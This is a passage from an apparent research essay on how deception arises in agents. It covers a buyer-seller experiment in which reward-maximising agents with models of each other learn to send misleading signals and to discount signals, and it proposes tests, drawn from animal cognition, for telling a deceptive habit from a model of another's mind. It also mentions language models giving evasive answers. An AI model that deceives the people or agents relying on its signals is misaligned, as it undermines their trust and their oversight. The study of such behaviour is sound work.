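2. A seller that models this buyer infers that it likes apples, and charges 18 for apples and 9 for oranges. The buyer buys apples and gains 2 + (20 − 18) = 4 in total.
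3. A buyer that models this seller takes the orange. The seller now charges only 9 for apples, and the buyer gains 1 + (20 − 9) = 12.
4. A seller that models *this* buyer no longer takes the orange at face value. If it charges 18 for apples, the buyer gains 1 + (20 − 18) = 3 and would have done better to be honest.

Alon and colleagues also found that buyers with sufficiently deep models of the sellers made their actions less informative about their preferences, and that sellers learned to reinterpret or disregard the buyers' signals. Neither side received a reward for deception or scepticism. Both behaviours came from maximising ordinary reward with a model of the other agent.

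The robots also became less informative and less responsive to signals, but only over dozens of generations, whereas agents with nested models can anticipate a response they have never met. The researchers built these models in, so the experiment doesn't show that reward alone would produce them. Modelling the receiver can also make an agent more honest, since a buyer that expects a sceptical seller has less to gain by taking the orange.

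### Telling a habit from a model

An experimenter who sees only an agent's behaviour can look for this kind of flexibility by changing the situation after training has finished:

| Change | An agent with a fixed habit | An agent with a working model of the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| A new receiver responds to signals in the opposite way | Keeps sending the same signals | Changes its signals once it has seen how this receiver responds |
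| The receiver already knows the truth | Goes on hiding it | Stops if hiding it takes any effort |
| The old channel closes and a new one opens | Has to learn to mislead all over again | Misleads through the new channel once it knows what the signals mean |

An agent that learns quickly could pass the test with new receivers without modelling them, so the experimenter has to look at its first few choices, before it could have learned much from rewards.

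Changing what the receiver knows is more revealing, provided the agent can't rely on a familiar cue. An agent could learn to stop hiding food whenever a rival faces the food, without any idea of what the rival knows. In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test for chimpanzees that avoids this problem and also suits artificial agents. The agent first learns from experience that it can see through one kind of screen but not through another that looks similar from outside. It then meets rivals behind each kind. Their behaviour gives it no new cue, so it can treat them differently only by using its own experience to work out what they can see.

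The evolved robot should fail all three tests. The red soldier might cope with unfamiliar opponents that resemble those it trained with, but it cannot track what they know. A planner would pass a test only if its designers had allowed for the change.

Language models are harder to test because they are trained on many descriptions of people deceiving one another through many kinds of channels. If a model deceives successfully through a new channel, it might be reproducing a pattern from those descriptions rather than using a model of other minds. Milkowski and Weninger attribute their imposters' evasive answers to competing pressures toward accuracy and task completion rather than deliberate manipulation, but they didn't vary what the listeners knew, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

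Capuchin alarm calls provide a natural version of the test with a new channel. Listeners react to barks, as well as hiccups, as if a predator were near, so a monkey that wanted others to believe in a predator could presumably use either call. Capuchins appear to give only hiccups falsely, which suggests a habit or an emotional trigger tied to that call. The comparison would be more convincing with evidence that barks drive other monkeys off a feeding platform as well as hiccups do.
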